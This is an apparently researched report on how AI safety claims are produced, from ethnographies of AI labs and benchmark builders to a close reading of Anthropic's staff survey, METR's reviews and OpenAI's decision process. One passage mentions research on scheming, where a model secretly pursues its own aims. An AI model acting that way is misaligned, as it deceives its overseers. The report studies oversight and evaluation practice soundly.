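An ethnographer refused access by a frontier lab could still do much of what Gusterson did. They could find out why staff joined, what staff thought of the risks before and after joining, and which achievements made colleagues trust their judgement. If people gained authority mainly by launching successful models, for example, that would help explain whose opinion counted when a safety claim was in doubt. The ethnographer could also ask whether confidentiality terms meant staff could discuss their doubts only with one another, and compare the company's public statements over several years with what staff remembered believing at the time.

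The researcher could not establish whether the elicitation behind a particular score was good enough, or which reservations were dropped from a draft risk report. For a disputed decision, such as Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low", they could try to interview everyone who took part, as Gusterson did for the 1993 meeting. The interviews might establish who won the argument, but they would be much less reliable on the exact wording of an objection or why somebody withdrew it. For those details, the researcher would need to see the drafts or attend the meetings.

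Outsiders do have one advantage over Gusterson, because anyone can run their own tests on an AI model once it is on sale. He could not test a bomb to see whether the designers' confidence was justified.

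## AI researchers at work: data, benchmarks and shared assumptions

Ethnographers who study AI researchers have usually had better access than Gusterson had at Livermore. Since the 1980s they have sat in on meetings, watched people write code and sometimes joined in the work. Most studied researchers at universities or at ordinary companies that use AI, rather than at frontier labs. Their findings are still relevant to safety claims, because those claims also depend on how people choose data, score tests and decide that they understand a model well enough.

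### What the engineers left out

The American anthropologist Diana Forsythe spent several years observing AI laboratories in the United States, starting in 1986. The researchers were building expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules. A medical system, for example, might contain hundreds of rules linking symptoms and test results to possible infections.

In *The Construction of Work in Artificial Intelligence* (1993), Forsythe compared what the engineers told her about their work with what she had seen them do. They talked about solving problems and writing programs, which they considered their real work. They left out the meetings, e-mails and seminars that took up much of their day.

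Forsythe found a similar omission in the expert systems. An engineer would usually interview a single expert and turn the answers into rules, but rarely watched the expert at work. Forsythe knew from anthropology that people do many things they can't describe, and she argued that the programs lacked whatever the experts had taken for granted. This helps explain why the systems often failed on cases slightly different from those their designers had in mind. It can't be the whole explanation, since no practical set of rules would cover every case even if the expert left nothing out.

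Expert systems of this kind are now obsolete. Engdahl notes in *Pixels and Weights* (2025), a study of computer vision laboratories, that with explicit rules an engineer could in principle trace the process from start to finish. Nobody can do that with a modern neural network. Forsythe's finding about how engineers describe their own work is less dated. If asked what their job involves, members of a safety team may describe experiments and code but leave out the meeting where a colleague talked them out of a doubt. Asking about a particular day would probably work better.

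### How a company came to trust its models

Samir Passi and Steven Jackson studied a corporate data science team in the United States for *Trust in Data Science* (2018). Passi spent six months working on the team's projects as a data scientist while observing the team. It built models for the company's own businesses, such as models to predict which customers were about to leave.

A good accuracy score was not enough to make people trust a model. The data scientists and business staff first had to work out what the score meant for the business. The business staff found a model credible if it confirmed what they already believed, but they learned little from it. Unexpected results were harder to judge because they could be either discoveries or mistakes. People also had to decide whether flawed data was good enough to use and how well they needed to understand a model before relying on it.

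Passi and Jackson concluded that trust depended on calculation and on negotiation between these groups. Passi had a stake in the projects he described, but this also let him see arguments that a visitor would have missed. The company had one advantage over a frontier lab, because it could eventually check which customers had left. A frontier lab that calls a catastrophe very unlikely has no such check, so its staff may trust a poor estimate for much longer.

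### Deciding what counts as the right answer

Developers often train and test a model against answers they treat as correct, which they call the ground truth. Florian Jaton, a sociologist, spent about two and a half years in a Swiss university laboratory that worked on image processing, studying how people make these answers. The scientists wanted a program that could find the most striking parts of a picture. As Engdahl recounts, they downloaded photographs from Flickr and paid online workers to draw rectangles around whatever stood out. The scientists then traced the features inside the rectangles by hand.

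The finished program could learn only what those workers had noticed and how the scientists had drawn it. Jaton summed this up in the title of a 2017 article, *We Get the Algorithms of Our Ground Truths*. His later work on a cancer immunotherapy dataset showed that new research can call the accepted answers into question.

His argument applies to some safety evaluations more than others. In a hacking test, the model either breaks into the target computer or it doesn't. In a test for deception, the testers first have to decide which answers count as deceptive, and another group might decide differently.

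Engdahl, a sociologist at Lund University in Sweden, studied the making of a much larger dataset. A big technology company and a group of universities wanted first-person video of daily life. About 15 local teams recruited almost a thousand people in several countries to wear cameras while they cooked, sewed or mended things. Engdahl followed the project online for 14 months, interviewed 15 scientists, and read its forum, code records and instructions.

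Engdahl found that the dataset's creators had done a good deal to shape footage they described as unscripted and captured "in the wild". They started with a list of activities from an American government survey and asked recruits to film the ones they normally did. They limited the time for each activity, because hours of cycling would be of little use to a computer. They showed recruits what a successful recording looked like and told them to keep tattoos out of view where possible. One recruit mentioned "performance anxiety". In one place, a team member delivered the camera and waited outside in a car until the recording was over.

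Workers at two companies in the Global South then described the footage in about four million sentences, which the project estimated took almost 30 years of work. Their instructions were to record actions and objects, as in "#C is slicing an apple", where "#C" is the camera wearer. The creators had no interest in what the wearer was trying to do or how they felt about it.

Engdahl concludes that the creators made a version of daily life rather than recording it as it happened. This is a fair criticism of the word "unscripted", but the creators used "in the wild" partly to mean homes rather than studios, and in that sense it was accurate. He also doesn't show that a model trained on the footage would do worse in a real kitchen, which would require testing one there.

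Safety testers also describe some of their scenarios as realistic. An ethnographer could follow one such scenario as Engdahl followed the dataset, noting who wrote it, what they removed and who decided it was close enough to real use.

### Understanding a model well enough to carry on

Engdahl spent four years among computer vision researchers and conducted 36 interviews. His closest observation was during a month at a leading university AI laboratory in North America, and he followed its papers, code and talks for about a year. He also studied three laboratories that adapted existing models to detect birds or cars, or to help with radiation therapy.

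The researchers at the North American laboratory built much of their work by joining existing components, which Engdahl calls "pipeline welding". To predict how a dancing couple would move next, one group collected online videos of couples dancing and used software to estimate each dancer's position in three dimensions. The group then trained its new model on these estimates, which one researcher called a "pseudo ground truth" because nobody had measured the dancers. Safety researchers take a similar risk when they use one model to grade another, since the grading model's mistakes can pass into the results.

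The researchers could not tell what a running model had learned by reading the numbers inside it. They watched graphs of its errors, looked at its output and removed parts of the system to see what changed. One told Engdahl that some experiments helped them understand the model's behaviour "but not necessarily why it works". They wanted to know enough to fix faults and plan the next experiment.

In one meeting, a researcher's colleague noticed that an animated body was moving in an S-shape and asked whether the shape came from the training data or the model had learned to generate it. The researcher replied that he had written it himself. Staff at a frontier lab have to ask a similar question when a model misbehaves in a test, because the wording of the test may have produced the behaviour.

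Engdahl argues that this partial understanding is normal in science, and that computer scientists had been spoiled by programs they could read line by line. Chemists and sociologists have always worked with things they can observe only in part. That is a good answer to people who treat neural networks as uniquely mysterious, but it is less reassuring about safety. A researcher who misreads a graph can rerun the experiment, but a company that publishes a claim of very low risk needs to understand how its model will behave in situations the company hasn't tested.

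Some of the researchers' practical knowledge never reached their papers. They called a clever adjustment a "trick" and a crude one a "hack", though they could disagree about which label fit. One researcher had learned a trick from a note attached to some code, which was to lower the rate at which a model learned from a large scene. Elicitation may depend on such tricks too. If so, two teams could follow the same published method and get different scores.

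### The people who build safety benchmarks

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring method that lets researchers compare models. The daily-life dataset's creators ran a contest based on their benchmark, with a cash prize, that drew about a hundred contestants. Outside scientists also reported errors in the data, which the creators corrected. Benchmark developers don't always get this kind of attention.

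Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks for generative AI. The interviews took place between November 2025 and January 2026 and lasted about an hour each. Four interviewees worked in industry at the time and one at a university. They worked on topics including mental health, bias, toxic language and human well-being.

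The developers thought benchmarks ought to measure progress, allow comparisons between companies and help hold those companies to account. But those in industry did not use published benchmarks to judge the safety of their employers' products. They relied on red teaming, complaints and other feedback, and records of what users did. They changed these internal tests as the products changed. One developer suspected that companies publicised safety benchmarks partly for public relations, because a good score let them say "oh, my product is okay". Another feared the scores would give developers a false sense of safety.

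They often didn't know whether anyone used their work. One had put a benchmark on a public website and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether other companies had adopted it. He had meant to maintain it but gave up because he had no reason to continue. Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. He assumed that companies would soon collect any published question as training data, so he estimated an expiry date for each set of questions.

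The developers also disagreed about how to handle conflicting answers from human raters. The one who worked on mental health found that even psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful, so he organised group discussions and several rounds of rating to bring their answers closer together. Another thought that such differences were often genuine, since people in different parts of the world recognise different stereotypes, and that a benchmark should include the whole range of views. Both approaches are defensible, but a model could pass under one and fail under the other, and someone who saw only the final score would not know that the developers had made this choice.

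Li and colleagues acknowledge that their five interviewees, recruited mainly through personal contacts, can't represent the field. The interviews also reveal little about the tests behind the most serious safety claims, because none of the five listed hacking, weapons or loss of control as their subject. The favourable account of internal testing comes from people describing their own workplaces, where no outsider could check it.

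### The people who use benchmarks

People interviewed for an earlier study, *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), were less impressed by internal tests. The 19 interviewees, all in the United States, had either used benchmarks at work or decided not to. They included academics, policy analysts and product developers.

Academics generally thought public benchmarks were a suitable measure of research progress. People in product and policy work used them to see which of two models was stronger, but often found them inadequate for important decisions. They found the same problem even with some benchmarks their own organisations had built for a particular task. They complained that the tests had unclear goals or did not resemble real use.

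The researchers were more willing to reject a model because of a benchmark than to accept one. A low score could keep a model out of use, but a high score did not guarantee that it would be used. On a test of dangerous abilities, a low score is the good result, so someone equally cautious would let a high score stop a release but would want more than a low score to approve it. Poor elicitation can also produce a low score, which is another reason for this caution.

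Hardy and colleagues also cite a study of five AI tools in an American hospital. The tools had scored well against answers that experts had labelled as correct, but none performed as well in the hospital as people had expected from those scores. The hospital could discover the shortfall because doctors used the tools on real patients.

Both interview studies found that people who know benchmarks well do not rely on them alone. This weakly supports MacKenzie's idea that those closest to a measurement doubt it more than those who merely use the result. The support is weak because neither group of researchers asked executives how much they trusted the same scores, and many of the people with doubts themselves used the results.

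### How the safety community spreads its ideas

Benchmark developers and their employers also have to decide which dangers to test for. In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues looked at where such priorities come from. Using Knorr Cetina's idea of an epistemic culture, they argued that several overlapping groups had merged into a single AI safety community, with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge.

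The groups shared an interest in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and in longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to the far future. They also worried about existential risk, or threats to humanity's survival. Money helped bring them together. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX set up a fund that supported many of their organisations. The fund closed when FTX went bankrupt later that year, but the community continued to grow.

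Ahmed and her colleagues describe four ways in which its ideas spread. Members build a community through web forums about the dangers of AI and through advisers who steer students towards careers in reducing them. They make forecasts, for example of when very powerful AI will arrive, which affect how urgent the problem seems. They write research papers that turn their concerns into technical problems. And they hold prize competitions for work on questions that the organisers consider important.

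These activities reinforce one another. The paper begins with an imagined student who joins a reading group, finds the forums and takes a job building language models at a technology company. In the evenings the student reads safety papers that other members posted. Eventually the student notices that the same community has influenced both their career and how companies and governments think about AI.

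This is a plausible account of how people come to share assumptions, and it suggests what an ethnographer might ask a safety team. Staff who learned about AI risk from the same books and forums may not notice that they have all left out the same possibility. But tracing an idea's origins doesn't show that it is wrong. A forecast has to be checked against events whether it spread through a forum or a university department. Ahmed and her colleagues also chose not to examine other communities in depth, so they can't show that AI safety is more inward-looking than, say, economics. Their paper appeared in a special journal issue that was openly critical of the AI industry. Tech Policy Press discussed the issue with Ahmed and other contributors in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*.

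### What safety researchers say about insularity

When somebody shared the paper's abstract on a forum that safety researchers read, one commenter complained that its introduction was hard to follow and never stated the main point. Several safety researchers discussed the underlying charge more seriously with the online publication Transformer for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, which describes a field whose members often share funders, offices and friends.

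Some defended the arrangement because it saves time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. He considered three months at the frontier equivalent to three years elsewhere. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, found it much easier to take on people he already knew, because he didn't have to vet them.

David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, has been more critical. In 2023 he listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual places. One was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." This is harder to defend than a reasonable wish to avoid a slow review, because a researcher's collaborators are the people most likely to share their assumptions.

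Transformer also quotes a group of scientists who compared research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, with attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language. They thought that a small, close-knit group of researchers who already expected dangerous AI might read too much into a model's behaviour. This shared belief would lead staff to exaggerate a risk, whereas companies are usually suspected of understating it. Both pressures could exist in the same company. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also a major funder of AI safety, which makes the article's criticism of the field somewhat more persuasive.

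### Counting the evidence

Two groups of researchers have since tried to measure how separate AI safety is from AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field. They used a language model to score how far each paper dealt with the other field's concerns, and classed 95.4 per cent as disengaged.

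That figure sounds worse than it is, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the other side, but their scoring also counts papers that simply never mention it. An engineer writing about a new training method may have no reason to mention it. The separation is also mutual, so it isn't specific to the safety community. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined co-authorship and also described both fields as densely insular.

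Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, examined whether safety research deals with racism against Black people. They had a language model classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, and it identified 2,182 papers on safety and 4,226 on ethics. None of the safety papers named a Black community in its title or abstract. Safety's share of all papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent over the period. The model also recorded the methods and evidence each paper used, and a paper could count under several headings.

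| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated scores | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| The inner workings of a model | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Systems already in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Safety researchers in this sample almost always studied models and rarely studied the people who use them. Only about 17 of the 2,182 papers drew on a system already in use. Some of this imbalance is due to the subject, since a researcher studying how a neural network stores information does not need to interview anyone. But a claim about the risk from a released model is partly a claim about what people will do with it, and these papers contain little evidence on that.

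The language model was given only titles and abstracts, so it would have missed evidence that appeared only later in a paper. A second model gave broadly similar labels for most categories, and when the two disagreed, a human reader agreed with the first in 96 of 131 cases. The sample also leaves out system cards, risk reports and other work that companies publish themselves, which is a larger problem for studying frontier labs. Only 11 of the safety papers were mainly about evaluating dangerous capabilities and 14 about scheming and deception, although these subjects are prominent in the companies' own documents.

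Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked whether anyone independent had tested the claims in alignment papers. In a pilot sample of ten papers, none cited an outside replication, audit or red-team study of its main claim, although nine discussed their own limitations. Navaie, who coded all the papers alone, concluded that independent checking cannot be common. With so small a sample, the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28 per cent. A new paper is also unlikely to cite a replication, because nobody has had time to do one. But it could cite an outside audit or red-team study done before publication, so the absence of those is stronger evidence that independent checking is uncommon.

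### The missing fieldwork

None of these studies is an ethnography of a frontier lab's safety team. It is unclear whether any independent academic has published one. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left the study of differences between the safety and ethics communities to sociologists and anthropologists, and called such fieldwork extremely important.

Ahmed and her colleagues have also worked on a second study, closer to this report's subject, of how people in alignment research do their work. It was still in progress when Princeton CITP, the university centre where they were based, announced a talk that would include it. Ahmed has also planned fieldwork on the utopian and dystopian futures that American AI engineers imagine, according to Luma's *Fan Fiction, Science Fiction, and the Epistemic Community of AI Safety*. That fieldwork might help explain what the engineers fear, but it would reveal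 less about how they judge a test result.

Access is probably the main obstacle. Li and colleagues had trouble recruiting people from industry even for a one-hour interview, and an ethnographer would need a company's permission to sit in on meetings for months. Outsiders also have fewer chances to gain access through joint research. *What holds AI safety together?*, an analysis of co-authorship in 200 safety papers, suggests that collaboration between institutions holds the field together. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the three institutions with the most papers, but their research appeared more closed to outsiders than that of universities and non-profits.

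## Anthropic's staff survey: from 16 answers to a published risk level

Outsiders can use documents to trace most of the steps behind at least one safety claim. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research as "very low". It published its argument, which relied mainly on a staff survey. The evaluator METR then reviewed the argument with access to some internal material, including the survey questions.

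Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) explains why the company worries about automated research. A government might gain a sudden lead in technology and use it to wage war or watch its citizens. Models with dangerous goals might exploit research that people had handed over to them. AI research might speed up so much that many other risks arrive at once. Anthropic thought the stakes could be higher than for any other threat in the report, perhaps several times higher. It also admitted that its staff had no consensus on how likely such outcomes were.

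Yet of the four threats in the report, Anthropic rated automated research the most confidently, as "very low" with no qualification. It rated both sabotage and the production of known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and novel weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

### Why Anthropic asked its staff

The argument depended on Opus 4.6 being far from able to run research by itself. If it was, Anthropic did not need to show that the model would behave well while doing so. Anthropic would normally have shown this limit with tests, but most of its automated tests had become too easy. *The Memo* (lifearchitect, 2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that these tests "no longer provide useful evidence" for ruling out that level of autonomy.

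One internal set of research tasks had a "rule-out threshold" of 0.6, which its designer chose by judgement. A model that scored below 0.6 was not equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, which neither ruled out equivalence nor proved it. According to the AI education company SmarterX, the model sped up a type of computer code by a factor of 427 in another test, above the threshold of 300 that represented 40 hours of human work. The model did less well on the hard part of a public software engineering test, solving about 21 of 45 problems on average.

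Anthropic was also tracking how fast its models improved. Its best estimate was that progress had been fairly steady for a year, but it had "low confidence" in this, which left the survey as the remaining evidence.

### The question and the five other answers

Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tooling and scaffolding. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work through long tasks. The company included people from general research channels and maintenance roles because earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users. Some of the respondents' experience was with versions of Opus 4.6 before the final one.

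METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reproduces the survey, which was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 was the AI Safety Level one step above the one Anthropic already applied to Opus 4.6. Staff read at the top that the survey was "one of our main inputs on ruling out or in ASL-4". The crucial question was in a table about capabilities that an entry-level researcher would have and "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". The lowest likelihood staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

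METR thought the title and the opening statement might make staff somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled out ASL-4. This criticism seems slightly too strong for the opening statement, which also mentioned ruling ASL-4 in. The table's heading is harder to defend, because it showed respondents what the company expected before they answered.

Eleven people chose the lowest answer and five chose something higher. Anthropic then messaged the five directly to clarify what they had meant. It disclosed this in its *System Card* (2026) for the model, explaining that they "had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold", or had become more pessimistic, on reflection, about what the model could do.

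It is reasonable to ask people what they meant by a surprising answer, but by contacting only the five, Anthropic could correct mistakes in only one direction. If some of the five had misunderstood the threshold, some of the other eleven may have too, and nobody appears to have asked them. For example, a respondent who thought the question was about replacing a senior researcher could have ticked "unlikely" while believing that the model might soon do an entry-level job. METR also worried that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it had received only summaries of the exchanges.

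One of the five never directly gave the lower answer. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". The company nevertheless wrote in its risk report: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

### What 16 answers can bound

Even if all 16 had chosen the lowest answer at once, without any follow-up, the survey would have shown only that each of them put the chance somewhere from zero to just under 50 per cent. Their answers would have been the same whether they all put it at 49 per cent or at one in a thousand. Getting the same answer from 1,600 people would not have narrowed that range.

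Multiplying the answers together would also be wrong, because the staff were all making a forecast about the same model, and many of them probably relied on the same colleagues and experience. One half multiplied by itself 16 times is about one in 65,000, which would be very low, but that calculation applies to 16 independent events.

The answers do limit how common the opposite opinion could have been among the staff. If 17 per cent of them had thought the threshold more likely than not, a random sample of 16 would have missed all of those people about one time in 20 (0.83^16 is about 0.05). So 16 low answers would give 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 17 per cent of the staff disagreed. With 15 answers, the limit is 18 per cent. In the original answers, five people had chosen a higher box, which gives a 95 per cent range of 11 to 59 per cent for the share of staff who would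 do so. Anthropic did not choose its respondents at random, so even these figures understate the uncertainty.

METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people enter any percentage. Either change would have shown whether staff thought the chance was very low, but not whether they were right. Checking that someone's forecasts of "under 1 per cent" are accurate would take about 300 of them in which the event never happened. METR doubted that staff could make such estimates well, because its own randomised trials had made it sceptical of what developers report about AI's effect on their work. It especially doubted that people could judge how much a model they had hardly used would improve with better elicitation.

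Anthropic could fairly answer part of this by pointing out that a 49 per cent chance of replacing an entry-level researcher is not a 49 per cent chance of catastrophe, since several other things would also have to go wrong. Suppose the chance of replacement were 40 per cent, the chance that this led to a dangerous acceleration 10 per cent, and the chance that the acceleration ended in catastrophe 5 per cent. The overall risk would then be 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.05, or one in 500. But the last two figures are invented, and the report contains no estimates to replace them. It also gives no number for "very low", so readers can't tell whether one in 500 would qualify.

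The written comments were probably better evidence than the count, because someone who doubts them can look for examples. Respondents said that Opus 4.6 could not manage vague, week-long tasks by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. They praised its "raw power" but thought it lacked taste and struggled to change a plan when it learned something new. Anthropic gave METR some examples of the model's mistakes. The same staff estimated that the model had made them 30 to 700 per cent more productive, with a median of 100 per cent, or a doubling of output. These estimates are compatible with the other answers, because a tool can double a researcher's output without being able to do the job alone, but they matter for a risk that is partly about speed.

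### How the wording changed

The result became firmer as it moved from the survey form to the report's summary, and firmer again in SmarterX's account, which was written for readers outside the company.

| Where | Wording | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Survey form | "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", assuming "modest" improvements in scaffolding and tooling | |
| System card | Five people first gave a higher answer, then explained or revised it | The fact that one of the five never gave the lower answer |
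| Risk report, table of evidence | "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined" | The five first answers and the word "modest" |
| Risk report, main text | "not at (or very close to) the point" of full automation, with risks "low for the time being" | The 50 per cent figure |
| Risk report, summary | "far from being able to fully automate" research, with a risk of "very low" | "For the time being" |
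| SmarterX | None of the 16 believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months | The 50 per cent figure and the improvements to tooling |

On Latour and Woolgar's scale, a qualified claim had become nearly a plain assertion. This does not show that anyone meant to mislead. The main text also contains the phrase "still far from full parity", so whoever wrote the summary chose the firmer of two phrases already there. Anthropic kept the 50 per cent figure in the column beside its "none of the participants" sentence, and a reader who also opened the system card would have learned about the five. Anthropic also warned in the main text that its conclusion was getting harder to demonstrate with concrete tests.

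Still, nearly all the changes point the same way. The most important is from "each of these people thinks it less likely than not" to "none of these people thinks it can". Someone who puts the probability at 45 per cent fits the first description, but may still think the possibility likely enough to prepare for.

The subject also changed, from one entry-level job in the question staff answered to automating research in any field in the report's conclusion. This is a cautious step for full automation, because a model that can't replace the most junior researcher can't replace all of them. But Anthropic's recommendations for the industry also cover models that "otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large research teams, and the survey covered acceleration only through its productivity estimates. METR gave the example of a model that writes all the code, runs all the experiments and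 analyses the results, while people decide only what to investigate. Such a model could speed up research enormously without automating it completely.

### METR's verdict

METR began its official review on 6 March 2026, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a private document about the evidence, including an internal review of the report, the survey questions and details of the follow-up. The METR team could discuss the material with Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel. METR sent a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft review on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April. The review appeared on 8 May, about three months after the model's release. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

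Anthropic could redact sensitive information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, but Anthropic made no redactions. Under this trial arrangement, Anthropic could also veto the whole review. It let METR say throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide, but METR still wanted future agreements to cover redactions only. An unused veto may still influence what reviewers write. These reviewers published a clear criticism of the company, which is some evidence that the veto did not restrain them much.

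METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the original report. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

This is good evidence about what the model could do, since many users would have tried to automate their work and some would have boasted about succeeding. But most of it did not exist in February, when Anthropic released the model. At that point Anthropic had the survey, the saturated tests and whatever else its staff knew. METR's agreement therefore supports the published rating but not the way Anthropic reached it. METR made this distinction in its table of claims, where it agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate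 research but marked itself "uncertain" whether this was enough to call the risk low.

METR also asked why AI research should serve as an early warning for every other field. Anthropic had used AI research as a stand-in because it was the field the company understood best. METR thought the assumption was probably correct but wanted an argument for it, and admitted that it lacked the expertise in biological weapons or hacking to investigate this itself.

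Most of METR's criticism concerned the analysis. In its original review, its one significant complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence was that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR suggested reporting instead that one person had not directly answered, and that the other 15 put the chance below 50 per cent after follow-up. A minor complaint was that Anthropic had left out the word "modest", which made the result sound slightly stronger. METR expected Anthropic to correct both points, so it removed them from the updated review.

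Anthropic deserves more credit than a company that had published only its rating. It disclosed the five higher answers without being asked, gave METR the survey questions and answered more than two dozen queries. METR found that the report's summaries were otherwise generally consistent with what it had seen in private. Outsiders can now criticise the survey largely because Anthropic published details of it or let METR describe them.

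### August: just under two

Anthropic's next risk report appeared in August 2026 and covered models up to 15 July. Claude was now writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic also had a test, absent from February's table of evidence, of how well a model could substitute for its researchers. Mowshowitz lists a score of 62.8 per cent for an unreleased model called Model 2, up from 54.8 per cent for Mythos Preview. The company raised its rating of the risk from automated research from "very low" to "low".

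The argument had moved from whether a model could replace a researcher to how much AI was speeding up research. This mattered because doubling the pace of research can cross Anthropic's threshold. The company publicly reported that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR also read a private version, which was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from the private figures for one leading indicator.

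The difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small for any available measurement to detect. If a year at double speed brings an 81-fold gain, as in the earlier example, a year at 1.97 times normal speed would bring a gain of about 76-fold. METR's own estimate from Anthropic's benchmark scores, using data up to October, was 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmarks gave values from 1.1 to 2.9.

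METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR concluded that the catastrophic risk had indeed been low. But it also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold" by July.

Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its best estimate, and the company had a reason to think the true figure was lower. A company with an estimate just under a limit still has to report it as under or over. But Anthropic reported the number because of the limit, and a reader who saw "not yet" would have assumed the estimate was some distance below it. The private version would have corrected this, because it included how close the estimate was and that the company thought it might be over the limit. In February,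 the missing qualifiers were available in another public document, but this time outsiders needed METR to point them out.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, later wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. His statement is closer to the private version than to the public one.

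METR reviewed the August report as part of a longer study inside the company. Mowshowitz points out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the report but had not. Anthropic had previously left METR's text untouched, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the companion to METR's review, reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster.

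Staff opinion remained a poor guide to the speed of research. In informal Slack polls in October, employees voted with emoji on how much faster the best internal model made their own work, and the average answer was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right, because a researcher who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for the training run to finish. It is therefore hard to know what Anthropic could have concluded in February from the median answer of 100 per cent.

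News reports simplified METR's estimate much as SmarterX had simplified the survey. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described Anthropic as developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but its opening summary omitted that the estimate applied only to well-specified tasks.

### What an observer could have seen

The published papers include the survey's lowest answer but not the reason for it. Somebody may have copied "more likely than not" from the definition of the threshold without considering what the answers would later be used to support. Or a colleague may have suggested a finer scale and somebody else rejected it. The form would look the same either way, but in the second case the company would have known about the weakness before it used the result. An observer at the meeting where staff drafted the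 questions could have learned which of these happened.

The direct messages matter even more. Asking "Which threshold did you have in mind?" encourages a respondent to explain their answer, while asking "Do you really think it could replace an L4?" (Anthropic's grade for an entry-level researcher) encourages them to back down. It would also help to know who sent the messages, whether that person was waiting for a result before the release, and how long the five took to reply. METR's summaries could not settle this, and the people involved may not remember their exact words. A researcher could settle it by reading the messages, if the company kept them and allowed access.

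An observer could also have asked why "none of the participants" included the person who never gave the lower answer. Whoever added up the results may have known that colleague well enough to be sure of their view. In that case, the sentence was a fair summary of what the team believed but an inaccurate account of the survey. The wording may also have been a mistake. The report's internal reviewers either missed it or accepted it, and their comments are not public.

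In the main text, Anthropic considered its evidence sufficient to call the risk "low for the time being", but a few pages later it called the risk "very low". Dated drafts would also show which phrase came first and whether anybody argued about the difference. Drafts of the August report would show when someone deleted the public text's sentence about possibly exceeding a factor of two. An observer could have asked that person whether they were protecting a commercial secret, shortening a long report, or trying to avoid press attention.

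## Employees' accounts of safety decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic

Employees could answer some of the questions that documents leave open, such as who asked for a change of wording and why. In autumn 2026, several current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke publicly about how their companies handle safety. Most of those who gave their names had resigned or lost their jobs, and the companies disputed part of what they said.

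### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework* provides for two internal reports. In a Capabilities Report, staff present test results and other evidence about whether a model has reached a threshold. In a Safeguards Report, they explain how the model could cause severe harm, what protections are in place and how well those protections work. The Safety Advisory Group reads the reports and may ask for more tests or recommend stronger safeguards.

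The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. The public sees the system card but neither internal report. A tester may therefore know how weak a result was without knowing what the chief executive heard about it.

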